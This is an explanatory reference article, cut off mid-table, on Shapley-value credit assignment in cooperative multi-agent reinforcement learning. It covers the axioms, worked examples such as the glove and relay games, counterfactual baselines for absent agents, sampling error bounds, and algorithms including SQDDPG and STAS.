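# Shapley-value credit assignment in multi-agent reinforcement learning and its robustness to exploitation

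## Shared rewards and the Shapley value

Shapley-value credit assignment is a method for training a team of learning programs that earn a single shared score. It gives each program a share of the score equal to what that program adds, on average, to the smaller teams its partners could have formed without it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve together and how they might split the proceeds. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning adopted it much later because they also needed to divide one reward among several agents, with no record of how much each had contributed.

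### One score for several learners

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a mapping from states to probabilities over actions. The agent learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct action. The training algorithm makes actions more likely if high rewards tend to follow them, and less likely otherwise. The aim is a high total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting less than earlier ones.

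Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, where the result of each agent's action depends on what the others do. Wang (2024), in *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, mentions rescue robots, traffic control and energy networks as applications. In the fully cooperative case, all the agents have the same reward function, so after each step they all receive the same number, called the team reward or global reward.

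Du and colleagues point out that a shared reward cannot distinguish an agent that does something useful from one that gets in the way. In an example calculated for this report, ten agents each add either 0 or 1 to the team reward, independently and with equal probability. Nine tenths of the variance in the reward that any one agent receives then comes from the other nine. The teammates are also learning, so their behaviour changes during training, and an agent has a hard time telling a partner's exploration from chance.

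Wang gives an example in which three agents receive the same reward, although only one does useful work and the other two contribute nothing. Training may therefore reinforce whatever the two idle agents happened to be doing, so that they stay idle. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem. The example is a little too pessimistic, because if an idle agent's choices make no difference, high rewards follow all its actions alike, and over enough trials no action should gain on the others. Wang also grants that learning from the shared reward can, under some conditions, reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. The shared reward is therefore aligned with the team's goal, but it is a very noisy measure of any one agent's contribution. An equilibrium can also leave two agents idle if neither can improve the result alone.

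Credit is the part of the team reward, or the training signal derived from it, that goes to one agent, and credit assignment is the problem of determining it. (The term also refers to the single-agent problem of finding which of an agent's past actions led to its current reward.) According to *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), most methods keep the shared reward and work out contributions inside the learning algorithm, while difference rewards give each agent its own reward, reflecting what it added to the team. Both approaches require a definition of an agent's contribution.

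### What an agent adds

A coalition is any subset of the agents, including the full team N and the empty set. The coalition value v(S) is the reward the team would earn if only the agents in S took part. So v(N) is the actual team reward, and the empty coalition has value 0. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, instead defined v(S) as the amount S can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. In a team with one common reward, no agent plays against the coalition, and those outside it are absent.

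Agent i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the change in value when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). It depends on who is already in S. For example, a goalkeeper adds a lot to ten outfield players but very little to a team that already has a goalkeeper.

The most obvious way to turn this into credit is to remove one agent at a time from the full team and measure how much v falls. Agent i's leave-one-out credit, also called the difference reward, is v(N) − v(N without i).

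Leave-one-out credit can add up to more than the team earned, even with only two agents. In the relay game, made up for this reference, robot A carries a parcel halfway and robot B carries it the rest of the way. A delivery earns 10 and a half-delivered parcel earns nothing, so v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 10. Without A the team earns 0, so A's leave-one-out credit is 10. B's is also 10, which brings the total credit to 20 when the team earned only 10. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham make the general point in their course slides, *The Shapley Value*, that if only the full team can earn anything, every member is essential, and they can't all receive the whole amount.

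Leave-one-out credits can also add up to less than the reward. If either robot could make the delivery alone, then v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 10, and removing one robot doesn't reduce the reward. Each robot therefore gets a credit of 0, even though together they earn 10. A training algorithm can still use these credits, because they don't have to add up to the reward for training. But they aren't shares of the reward, so dividing it between the robots requires another rule.

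### Averaging over orders of arrival

Wang introduces Shapley's rule in steps. The agents join one at a time in a fixed order, and each receives its marginal contribution to those already present. These rewards add up to exactly v(N), because each arrival moves the running total from one coalition's value to the next. But the order is arbitrary, and in the relay game the robot that joins second receives all 10, even though the two robots play equivalent parts. Shapley therefore averaged each agent's marginal contribution over every possible order.

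With n agents there are n! orders. Many of them put the same group ahead of agent i, so one can collect terms and sum over coalitions instead:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ(v) is the Shapley value of agent i, the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The factorial weight is the probability that exactly the members of S are ahead of i when all n agents line up in random order. The members of S can line up ahead of i in |S|! ways and the remaining n − |S| − 1 agents can line up behind in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, out of n! possible orders. Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* writes the weight as (|S| − 1)!(n − |S|)!/n! because its S includes agent i, but the result is the same.

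The Shapley value weights coalitions unequally. With three agents, agent i is equally likely to join first, second or third, so it joins an empty coalition, a single teammate or both teammates with probability 1/3 each. The empty coalition and the pair of teammates therefore each get weight 1/3, while each of the two single teammates gets 1/6. Ten agents have 1,024 possible coalitions and twenty have over a million, so practical methods for larger teams have to estimate the Shapley value.

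For two agents the whole formula fits on one line. If A arrives first it adds v(A). If it arrives second it adds v(AB) − v(B). The average is

credit of A = ½ [ v(A) + v(AB) − v(B) ]

and the credit of B is the same with the letters swapped. In the relay game A gets ½(0 + 10 − 0) = 5, and so does B. If either robot can deliver alone, each gets ½(10 + 10 − 10) = 5, where leave-one-out credit gave nothing. An uneven case: if A alone earns 6, B alone earns 2 and together they earn 10, then A gets 7 and B gets 3. Each robot keeps what it could have earned by itself, and they split the extra 2 down the middle. That holds for any two-agent game.

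### The four axioms

Averaging over queues looks like one reasonable convention among many. The case for it is that a short list of requirements leaves no alternative. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives the list as follows, with the third item under the name "dummy player":

- Efficiency: the credits add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two agents that contribute the same to every coalition get the same credit.
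- Null player: an agent that contributes nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two others, each agent's credit in it is the sum of its credits in the two.

Shapley proved in 1953 that the rule above is the only one that satisfies all four axioms. The number of axioms varies between sources, but the theorem is the same. Sobolev, for instance, lists three because he combines efficiency and the null player axiom.

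The standard proof starts with a game in which a group earns a fixed amount c if it includes every member of some coalition T, and nothing otherwise. The agents outside T are null players and get 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal credit, and efficiency makes each share c divided by the size of T. The relay game is of this kind, with c = 10. Every game is a sum of such games, if c can be negative, so additivity fixes the credits in every game.

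The derivation of the Shapley value therefore relies heavily on additivity, the axiom with the least claim to be about fairness. Serrano calls it a mathematical property that keeps the computation simple. Additivity is useful in reinforcement learning because the reward for a whole run is usually a sum of rewards from many steps. Dividing the reward at each step then gives the same totals as dividing it at the end, as long as the coalition values add up in the same way. H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the Shapley value can also be derived without additivity, from efficiency, symmetry and marginality. Marginality requires that an agent whose marginal contributions are the same in two games get the same credit in both.

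"Efficiency" here means only that the agents' shares add up to v(N), the full team's total. Serrano notes that when groups can interfere with each other, the full team may not produce the highest total, and the axiom still divides v(N) exactly.

### A large share is not yet exploitation

The Shapley value gives equal robots equal credit. The glove game is the usual example of an unequal result, and Apartsin and Holzman (2003), in *The core and the bargaining set in glove-market games*, describe it as a traditional classroom case. One player, L, owns a left glove, and two others, R1 and R2, own a right glove each. A left-right pair is worth 1, and an unmatched glove is worth nothing. Whatever order the players arrive in, exactly one of them completes the pair and receives the 1.

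| Order of arrival | Who completes the pair |
| --- | --- |
| L, R1, R2 | R1 |
| L, R2, R1 | R2 |
| R1, L, R2 | L |
| R1, R2, L | L |
| R2, L, R1 | L |
| R2, R1, L | L |

L collects in four orders out of six and each right-glove owner in one. The Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

Each of the three players brought one glove, and bringing a left glove takes no more effort than bringing a right one. L gets four times as much as each of the others because left gloves are scarce. Shapley calculated a table of such markets and observed that the value favours the "short" side, the one with fewer gloves. With one left glove and eight right ones, the left-glove owner gets about 0.89 and each of the others gets about 0.014. The right-glove owners still get something, whereas a competitive market would drive the price of their gloves to zero.

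Shapley credit measures how much the others depend on an agent, which can differ from the agent's effort or size. One of Serrano's examples is a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties have 48 seats each, four have one seat each, and 51 votes pass a motion. Each large party gets 0.3 of the credit and each one-seat party gets 0.1. A one-seat party gets a third as much credit as a large party with a forty-eighth of the seats, because the large parties need the small ones to win. Shapley gives a more extreme example, in which a landlord owns a field but does no work on it. If two peasants each bring in one unit of crop, the Shapley value gives the landlord half the harvest.

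Many people would call that exploitation, perhaps rightly in everyday speech, but a narrower meaning is more useful for credit assignment. Here, exploitation means raising one's own credit by behaviour that lowers the team reward, or that takes credit from others without adding value. A dominant agent does most of the work or receives most of the credit, whether or not this harms anyone. L, the owner of the only left glove, is dominant but has exploited nobody. L was dealt a scarce glove, and under the four axioms it receives 2/3 because of that scarcity. Someone who objects to the landlord's half should probably question the coalition values, which count owning the field as a contribution, before questioning the division.

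The size of an agent's share isn't enough to tell whether it sabotaged the team, as a variation on the glove game shows (the story is this reference's own, but the values are in Shapley's table). Suppose two players have a left glove each and two have a right glove each. They form two pairs, for a total of 2, and each player gets 1/2. Then one left-glove owner ruins the other's glove, which leaves the same gloves as in the original game. The saboteur's credit rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while the team's total falls from 2 to 1. The three players who still have gloves get 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, exactly as in the original game, so one would have to know what the game was like before the sabotage to tell the two cases apart.

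In cooperative game theory, the core is the set of divisions under which every coalition receives at least what it could earn alone, so none has a reason to leave. The core can be empty, as in Serrano's example of three players who divide 1 by majority vote, where under any proposed split some pair could do better by themselves. A game is convex if an agent adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. *Cores of Convex Games* describes this as the incentive to join a coalition increasing as the coalition grows. The core of a convex game is never empty and contains the Shapley value. The relay game is convex, but the glove game isn't, because R1 adds 1 to L alone and nothing to L and R2 together. The glove game's Shapley division is outside the core because L and R1 receive 5/6 between them but could earn 1 without R2.

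### The game does not stay fixed

So far, the value v of every coalition has been taken as given, and the axioms then determine the division. Serrano points out that v does not show the strategic choices behind the numbers, and that the basic model assumes outsiders cannot prevent a coalition from getting its value. Shapley attached conditions of his own, including that whoever carries out a threat against a coalition should lose almost nothing by doing so, since otherwise v would understate what the coalition can get.

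Learning agents do not fit this picture well, because their policies determine what each coalition would earn, and training changes the policies. Usually this is the purpose of training. A robot that learns to carry parcels faster, for example, raises the value of every coalition it belongs to. But in the two-agent formula, A's credit is ½[v(A) + v(AB) − v(B)], which goes up if v(AB) rises, if v(A) rises, or if v(B) falls. Only a rise in v(AB) increases the team reward.

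Shapley described something similar in a 1967 footnote. When right gloves outnumber left gloves by one, he wrote, the right-glove owners might choose two of their number to withdraw from the market, making left gloves the surplus. Fewer pairs would form, but the price of right gloves might well go up. He was writing about market prices, but his table of values shows that withdrawing gloves can also raise Shapley credit. With four right gloves and three left, the total is 3 and the right-glove owners together get about 1.09. If two of them withdraw, the total drops to 2 and the remaining two together get 1.30, enough to compensate the pair who left and still gain. If only one withdrew, the right-glove owners would get even more, 1.50, and the total would stay at 3.

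Each of those divisions satisfies all four axioms for its own game. The axioms don't cover the change from one game to the other, and a learning agent changes the game at every update. This raises the question of whether agents that train on their Shapley credit will increase it by making the team better or by changing the game in their favour at the team's expense.

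## What the team would have earned without an agent

The Shapley formula needs a value for every coalition, but an episode, meaning one complete run of the task, supplies only v(N). The other values belong to runs that never happened, so whoever computes the credits has to decide what "without agent i" means and then obtain a value for it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe the same problem in a neighbouring field, where the "players" are a model's input features and the model gives an output only for a full set of them. One common practice replaces the missing features with values that fit the features still present, and another chooses the replacements without regard to those features.

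### A stand-in for the missing agent

The simplest way to simulate an agent's absence is to leave it in the environment and override its actions. The episode then runs again, and the teammates react to the substituted actions with their existing policies.

*Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) compared three stand-ins for a missing agent: one that does nothing (a "no-op"), one that acts at random, and one that copies the actions of a randomly chosen teammate. One test environment was Harvest, a game in which six agents pick apples and a tree stops producing them once it has been stripped bare. All three stand-ins gave sensible comparisons between the agents, but the amounts of credit differed a lot. The average gap was 73.1 units of reward between no-op and random, and 20.5 between random and copying. The team earned about 450 in total, or 75 per agent,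 so the first gap is nearly as big as an average share.

Heuillet and colleagues prefer the no-op because random movers strip trees and bump into borders, and this damage affects the credits. That seems right, but it can't be the whole explanation. The "empty" coalition is a team of only stand-ins, which may earn something, so the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅) instead of v(N). The full team's reward, v(N), doesn't depend on the stand-in. The random method gave lower credits overall, so if the estimates are close to the exact values, six random movers must have earned more than six motionless ones, presumably by running into apples.

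A frozen baseline policy, such as an older copy of the agent, changes the credits in the same way. In the two-robot relay game, each robot's Shapley value is 5 when the stand-in is a no-op, which measures the value of having the robot at all. If the stand-in is instead an older copy that completes its half of the route eight times in ten, one current robot with one old copy earns 8 on average, and two old copies earn 6.4. Each current robot's Shapley value then drops to 1.8, which measures how much the robot has improved since the copy was made.

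A no-op also introduces bias, because an idle robot can still block a corridor. Heuillet and colleagues checked one case in Harvest, where an agent with near-zero credit was wandering about without picking apples. When they took it off the map, the reward stayed at about 450. This is reassuring, although an agent that does nothing useful is the easiest kind to remove without changing the reward.

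### Masking a record or replaying it

A team of language models leaves a written record of its run, and editing that record takes less computation than running the team again. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) edits the record of a team in which a planner splits up a question and hands the parts to workers. The method masks one worker's part of the finished record and uses the drop in score as that worker's credit. It leaves the environment, the other agents and their interactions unchanged, so the other agents cannot respond to the missing part.

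Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose a replay instead. They keep the record up to the absent agent's first turn. The remaining agents then write new messages with the same random seeds, while the absent agent produces only a baseline output. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies a small version to a team of two, prompting the second agent again without the first agent's message.

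The two methods can give different credits for the same behaviour. In a made-up episode, a planner has to report the population of a town. It asks a worker, the worker replies with the correct figure, and the planner writes the final answer, which earns 10. If the worker hadn't replied, the planner would have answered from memory and been right six times in ten. Without the planner, the worker never receives the question, so v(worker) = 0.

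| Planner's final answer | Method | Value of the planner alone | Worker's leave-one-out credit | Worker's Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refers to "the figure above" | Masking | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Repeats the figure | Masking | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Either of these | Replay | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The worker does the same thing in every row. Masking overstates its credit in the first row, because the planner has no chance to make up for the missing reply. Masking understates its credit in the second row, because the planner's words still include the worker's figure.

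How much of an action's effect comes through other agents' responses depends on the task. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) measures this in a simulation where a clinician and an AI assistant failed to treat a sepsis patient. If the clinician had overridden the assistant's advice at one step, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 82%. The paper attributes 45.6% of this effect to what the clinician and the assistant would have done afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition. Splitting the effect takes some care because the effect measured with all later actions held fixed and the effect that comes through those actions don't always add up to the total.

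Replay also keeps the planner's policy fixed, along with whatever the planner wrote before the worker's first turn, including a plan that relied on having a worker. A planner trained without a worker from the start might have learned to find the figure itself nine times in ten, which would reduce the worker's leave-one-out credit to 1. None of the methods described here retrains the remaining agents, since that would take a training run for every coalition.

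Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, criticise removal itself. They prove that deleting a message changes what every later reader of it receives, and that this can shift the estimated credit by an amount that more runs do not reduce. Their own method replaces the message with others that the same agent might have written, and runs the rest of the team to the end each time. This instead measures how good the message was compared with the agent's usual ones. The shift from deletion is the same for every alternative message at a given point, and they describe it as the value of the agent's presence, which is what a coalition value is supposed to measure. The narrower worry for coalition values is that a teammate that has never seen an empty reply may handle it badly, and the absent agent then gets credit for the teammate's poor response.

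### Noise and luck in a replay

Chen and colleagues call a restart exact if the record it starts from contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about who speaks. Truly random parts can be drawn again, but this adds noise. They offer no guarantee if something relevant is neither recorded nor redrawn, such as a change the agents made to an outside database.

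Luck can also distort the comparison between runs with and without the agent. Suppose the reward is 10 or 0, depending on a coin flip that no agent can influence. If we compare one run with the agent to one without it, using a separate flip for each, the difference is 10 a quarter of the time and −10 just as often. If both runs use the same flip, the difference is always 0, which is the correct credit.

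Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, apply this idea to a single agent by treating its actions at different times as the players. In their test problem, the first action selects one of two branches. On the "skill" branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the "luck" branch, a coin flip decides the reward, whatever the agent does. Their method replaces some of the actions and recomputes the run, reusing the recorded random outcomes wherever the state and action match the record and drawing new ones elsewhere. The last action on the luck branch then gets no credit, and the first action gets more credit when it leads to the skill branch. None of the other methods they tested got both results right. Their method also needs a baseline for the replaced actions, which can be random behaviour, a fixed reference policy, or the agent's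 own current policy. Using the current policy shows whether a particular action mattered compared with what the agent usually does.

For teams, the useful part is the reuse of random draws, which helps only until the two runs diverge. With language models, even identical seeds don't guarantee identical runs. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested single models on school mathematics problems by swapping one token (a word or part of a word) and comparing the continuations. When he sent the same batch of requests twice with the same seeds, 9–23% of the credit estimates changed sign, counting changes to or from zero but excluding estimates that were zero in every run. Feeding the text back in as a new prompt, as published methods do, added another 14–28 percentage points. The cause was rounding, which depends on how the server groups its requests, and software that removes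 this dependence also removed every disagreement. The errors averaged about zero, so they have little effect on credit averaged over many replays but make credit from a single replay unreliable.

Randomness in the models' outputs adds more noise. Chen and colleagues scored alternative first messages in chains of different lengths, using four continuations of each message, and checked whether two halves of the data ranked the messages alike. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents in the chain and 0.01 with ten. The noise grew somewhat in the longer chain, but the main change was that the first message affected the result much less.

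### Sampling orders of arrival

Even with a settled meaning of absence, n agents have 2ⁿ coalitions, and each may need many episodes. The usual remedy is permutation sampling, which Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, set out as a short algorithm:

1. Draw a random order of all the agents.
2. Add the agents one at a time in that order, and find the value of each coalition along the way.
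3. Record for each agent how much the value changed when it joined.
4. Repeat for m orders and average each agent's changes.

Each order requires at most n new coalition values, because each value serves as both the end of one agent's contribution and the start of the next one's. The credits from each order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the averaged credits do too. Heuillet and colleagues instead drew a separate coalition for each agent and ran it with and without that agent, which takes 2n episodes per round and no longer guarantees that the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅).

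In this example, the planner P has a second, less reliable worker, Y, besides worker X. P earns 6 alone, 10 with X, 8 with Y and 10 with both. Coalitions without P earn nothing.

| Order | P | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P, X, Y | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| P, Y, X | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| X, P, Y | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| X, Y, P | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Y, P, X | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Y, X, P | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

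If the sample consists of the second and third orders, the estimates are 8, 1 and 1. They add up to the correct total of 10, but they give the two workers equal credit when X's true credit is four times Y's. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the shares are correct.

*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) states that the estimator is unbiased for a given game, meaning that its estimates are right on average over many samples. Maleki and colleagues show how many sampled orders, m, are enough to keep one agent's error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If the agent's marginal contributions span a range r, m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) is enough. If their variance σ² is known instead, m ≥ σ² / (δε²) is enough. Worker X's contributions run from 0 to 4, so an error below 0.5 with 95% probability takes 119 orders by the first formula and 178 by the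 second. Sampling that many makes no sense for a game with only six orders, but neither formula contains the number of agents. Halving the error takes about four times as many orders.

They also suggest sampling separately for each coalition size. Worker X always adds 0 when it joins first and 2 when it joins last. It adds either 4 or 0 when it joins second, so only that position needs repeated sampling.

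A guarantee for all agents at once requires more orders. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) gives a bound of (2r²n/ε²) ln(2n/δ) orders, where r is now the range of the coalition values and ε limits the length of the vector of all agents' errors. With rewards between 0 and 10, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, twenty agents need about 26,700 orders, or about 530,000 coalition values, which is about half of the total. For thirty agents, the bound is about 1.3 million values out of more than a billion, so the saving is large only in large teams.

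These formulas assume that v(S) is known exactly, but in reinforcement learning it is an average over random episodes. Heuillet and colleagues needed about ten hours on a six-core processor to estimate credits for five Harvest agents with 1,000 samples per agent. In a chase with three equally fast predators, their sampled credits were within 5% of the exhaustively calculated ones on average. When the predators had different speeds, the difference was 8% for two of them and 53% for the slowest, whose credit was close to zero. Three predators have only eight coalitions, and the exhaustive calculation took 8,000 episodes compared with 6,000 for sampling, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate sampling is for teams large enough to need it.

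Taking more samples brings the estimate closer to the Shapley value of the game that the stand-in, mask or replay defines, but it doesn't correct a poor definition of an agent's absence.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid reruns. They use a language model to trace which messages the final answer drew on, then calculate Shapley values from the trace. For three agents answering medical questions, this saved 85.7% of the model calls, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.814 with the ranking from exhaustive reruns. The method has the same weakness as masking, because the record of the population question shows that the worker supplied the figure but not that the planner could have supplied it itself six times in ten.

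### Values predicted by a network

The other way to save episodes is to train a neural network, called a critic, to predict the team's future reward from what the agents observe and do. In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) train a critic on the full team's play. For five sampled subsets per agent at each step, they replace the absent agents' actions with zeros in the critic's input and leave the observations and the teammates' current actions unchanged. Teammates' later responses to the absence can appear only in the critic's prediction. Since a critic normally predicts reward under the current policies, the agent is in effect missing for one step rather than for the whole episode.

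The critic has to predict rewards for teams it has hardly seen. Suppose that both robots in the relay game always do their part, so every episode in the data ends in a delivery worth 10. Let x be 1 if A does its part and 0 otherwise, and define y the same way for B. The formulas 10xy and 10x both fit these data perfectly, but the first gives each robot a credit of 5 and the second gives A all 10. Distinguishing between the formulas would require episodes in which a robot failed to do its part.

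Exploration supplies some data on partial coalitions, but mostly on nearly complete ones. If each of ten agents is idle in 5% of steps, independently of the others, then five or more are idle together in about six steps out of 100,000. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so 60% of an agent's credit depends on what it adds to groups of five or fewer other agents, where the predictions have the least data behind them. These predictions are even less reliable if the zeros that replace absent agents' actions don't correspond to any action in the training data.

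Chen and colleagues measured a critic's accuracy under much easier conditions. In their two-agent mathematics team, the critic ranked alternative messages that came from the same policy as its training data. Its ranking correlated at 0.29 with a reference based on 16 actual continuations per message. A ranking based on four continuations per message reached 0.69, and two of the 16-continuation references correlated with each other at only 0.73. Training the critic on two or four times as many runs did not close the gap. This was one critic on one kind of task, but predicting the team's reward without an agent should be harder still.

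Imprecise credits can still be good enough for training. Li, Kuang and colleagues varied the number of sampled subsets per agent on one StarCraft battle and found that four were enough. But a critic's errors, unlike those from sampling orders, depend on how the agents behave, because their play determines which coalitions appear in the data. An agent can therefore change the errors in its credit by changing its behaviour.

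## Shapley credit in cooperative reinforcement learning

Since 2019, researchers have built several algorithms that train agents on Shapley credit. The six described here all fit neural networks to the full team's reward and rely on the networks' design, or on extra conditions, to divide that reward among the agents. None of them runs partial coalitions to measure the reward each coalition gets.

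Most of the algorithms use Q-values. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the average total reward that follows if the team takes the joint action a in state s and then keeps to its current policies. Later rewards count less, by a factor γ per step (0.99, for example). Training uses information about the whole team, but each finished policy uses only what its own agent observes.

### Credits trained to add up

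An early version is SQDDPG, short for Shapley Q-value deep deterministic policy gradient, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Shapley Q-value*. They put Q-values in place of the coalition values in Shapley's formula. If C is a coalition without agent i, the agent's marginal contribution in state s is

Φᵢ(C) = Q(s, actions of C and i) − Q(s, actions of C)

and its credit, the Shapley Q-value, is the average of Φᵢ(C) over random orders of arrival. Learning both Q-values for every coalition and subtracting them would be difficult and unstable, so a single network outputs the difference directly. Its input is the state and the actions of i and the members of C, with zeros in place of everyone else's actions. The average output over M sampled coalitions is the agent's credit, Qᵢ.

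The training loop has four steps:

1. The agents act, with some random noise for exploration, and the algorithm stores the state, the actions, the team reward r and the next state.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored steps, samples M coalitions for each agent and computes the credits.
3. It adjusts each agent's policy in the direction that raises that agent's own credit.
4. It adjusts the credit networks to reduce the error ½ [r + γ Σ Qᵢ(next step) − Σ Qᵢ(this step)]².

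The error in step 4 measures deviation from the Bellman equation, which requires the value of the present state to equal the present reward plus the discounted value of the next state. SQDDPG applies this equation to the sum of the credits because the environment supplies only a team reward.

This constrains the individual credits only very loosely. In the relay game, a delivery earns 10 and neither robot can earn anything alone. If every stored episode ends in a delivery, credits of 5 and 5 give an error of zero, but so do credits of 10 and 0, or 12 and −2.

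With M = 1, even correct marginal contributions count as an error (this is the reference's own calculation). Each robot adds 0 if it arrives first and 10 if it arrives second. The algorithm samples coalitions separately for each robot, so the two contributions add up to 0 a quarter of the time, 20 a quarter of the time and 10 otherwise. The average error is 25, whereas a network that ignores the coalition and always outputs 5 has no error. With M samples, the average error of the correct contributions falls to 25/M, but Wang and colleagues used M = 1 in two of their three test environments. Any resemblance between the credits and Shapley values must therefore come mostly from the variety of the data and the form of the network.

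The experiments compared SQDDPG with four other algorithms. Independent A2C and independent DDPG give each agent its own critic, which uses only that agent's observations. MADDPG gives each agent a critic that uses information from the whole team and predicts the team reward. COMA compares the team's Q-value for the action an agent took with the average over the actions it could have taken, which is close to leave-one-out credit.

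In Cooperative Navigation, three agents have to cover three targets without colliding. SQDDPG learned fastest, and sampling more coalitions (a larger M) sped up learning further, although M = 1 reached nearly the same final performance. Wang and colleagues expected all the other algorithms except independent A2C to catch up with more training. In Prey-and-Predator, three predators chase a randomly moving prey. SQDDPG's predators caught it in about 25 turns, the fewest of the five algorithms.

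In the third environment, Traffic Junction, cars can only accelerate or brake, and they see only the squares next to them. An episode succeeds if no cars collide. The table shows success rates, in percent, over 1,000 test episodes.

| Version | Most cars at once | Independent A2C | Independent DDPG | COMA | MADDPG | SQDDPG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 5 | 65.0 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
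| Medium | 10 | 67.5 | 84.2 | 82.5 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
| Hard | 20 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 85.3 | 84.2 | 87.0 |

MADDPG is the most informative comparison because it trains every agent on the team reward. SQDDPG beat it by 1.1 percentage points on the medium version and 2.8 on the hard one. With 1,000 episodes each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, not counting variation between training runs. The table is therefore weak evidence that Shapley credit beats a shared reward, though Shapley credit does beat fully independent learning on the hard version.

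Wang and colleagues also checked whether the credits looked fair by correlating them with the inverse of each predator's distance to the prey in Prey-and-Predator. The correlation was 0.32 for SQDDPG, 0.13 for COMA, and 0.05 or less for the other methods. Inverse distance therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in SQDDPG's credits. Distance is also a rough measure of contribution, since the team reward depends only on the closest predator.

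### When the reward comes at the end

Some tasks give no reward until the episode is over, so the algorithm has to divide it over time as well as between agents. In 2024, Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *STAS*, treated both as one fitting problem. Their model predicts a credit φᵢ(t) for every agent i at every step t, and training reduces

[R − Σₜ Σᵢ φᵢ(t)]²

where R is the reward for the whole episode. The model has two main parts, both built from attention layers, which combine many inputs with learned weights. One part summarises each agent's own history up to the present step. The other combines the agents' summaries, and random masks hide the agents outside a sampled coalition. Every so often the algorithm refits the model to stored episodes. In between, each agent trains on its own predicted credits with a standard single-agent algorithm, as if they were ordinary rewards.

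The histories affect which agent gets credit. In the relay game, suppose A carries the parcel at step 1 and B at step 2. A model that assigns 5 to each step can give A the first 5 and B the second. A model that assigns all 10 to step 2 fits the total equally well, but if credit depended only on the actions at that step, B would get everything, because A has nothing left to do. In STAS, A's summary at step 2 includes its earlier work, so the model can still give A a share. However, the fitting error doesn't require this, because it depends only on the total, as in SQDDPG.

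The method also assumes that the final reward is roughly a sum of rewards from single steps. Chen and colleagues designed a test environment, Alice & Bob, in which Alice fetches a key that opens the door to Bob's room, Bob fetches a key that opens the door to Alice's, and only then can the two agents reach the treasure together. They also used Cooperative Navigation and a predator–prey task, with all rewards held back until the end. The baselines included COMA, SQDDPG and QMIX, which splits a team's Q-value into separate values for the agents.

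### Credits from a separate critic

Shapley Counterfactual Credits, the 2021 method of Li and colleagues, separates the prediction of team reward from its division. The central critic described earlier, f, learns the team's Q-value from the team reward alone, and zeros stand in for the actions of absent agents. For a group S that includes agent i, the agent's marginal contribution is

f(everyone except the other members of S) − f(everyone except S)

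This calculation starts with the full team and removes agents, whereas Shapley's formula starts with no agents and adds them. Both give the same average, because reversing every order in which agents can join gives every order in which they can leave. In the last step, each agent moves its value estimate Qᵢ towards its credit by reducing (Qᵢ − credit)², and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate.

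The critic's error now concerns only the team's value, so the problem with M = 1 in SQDDPG doesn't arise. A smaller problem is that Li and colleagues take a plain average over random groups. If every group is equally likely, the average result is the Banzhaf index, a relative of the Shapley value that gives all coalitions the same weight. In the glove game, the Banzhaf index gives the left-glove owner 3/4 and the others 1/4 each, a total of 1.25 when the team earned 1. To get the Shapley value, one would have to draw the group's size first, with all sizes equally likely, and then a group of that size.

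They tested the method on battles in the computer game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit. Two of the baselines in the table, VDN and QMIX, split the team's Q-value into a separate value for each agent. In VDN these values add up to the team's value, while QMIX requires only that the team's value never falls when an agent's value rises. Another baseline, QPD, traces the critic's output back to each agent's inputs. The table shows average win rates in percent.

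| Own units (enemy the same unless noted) | VDN | QMIX | QPD | COMA | SQDDPG | Shapley Counterfactual Credits |
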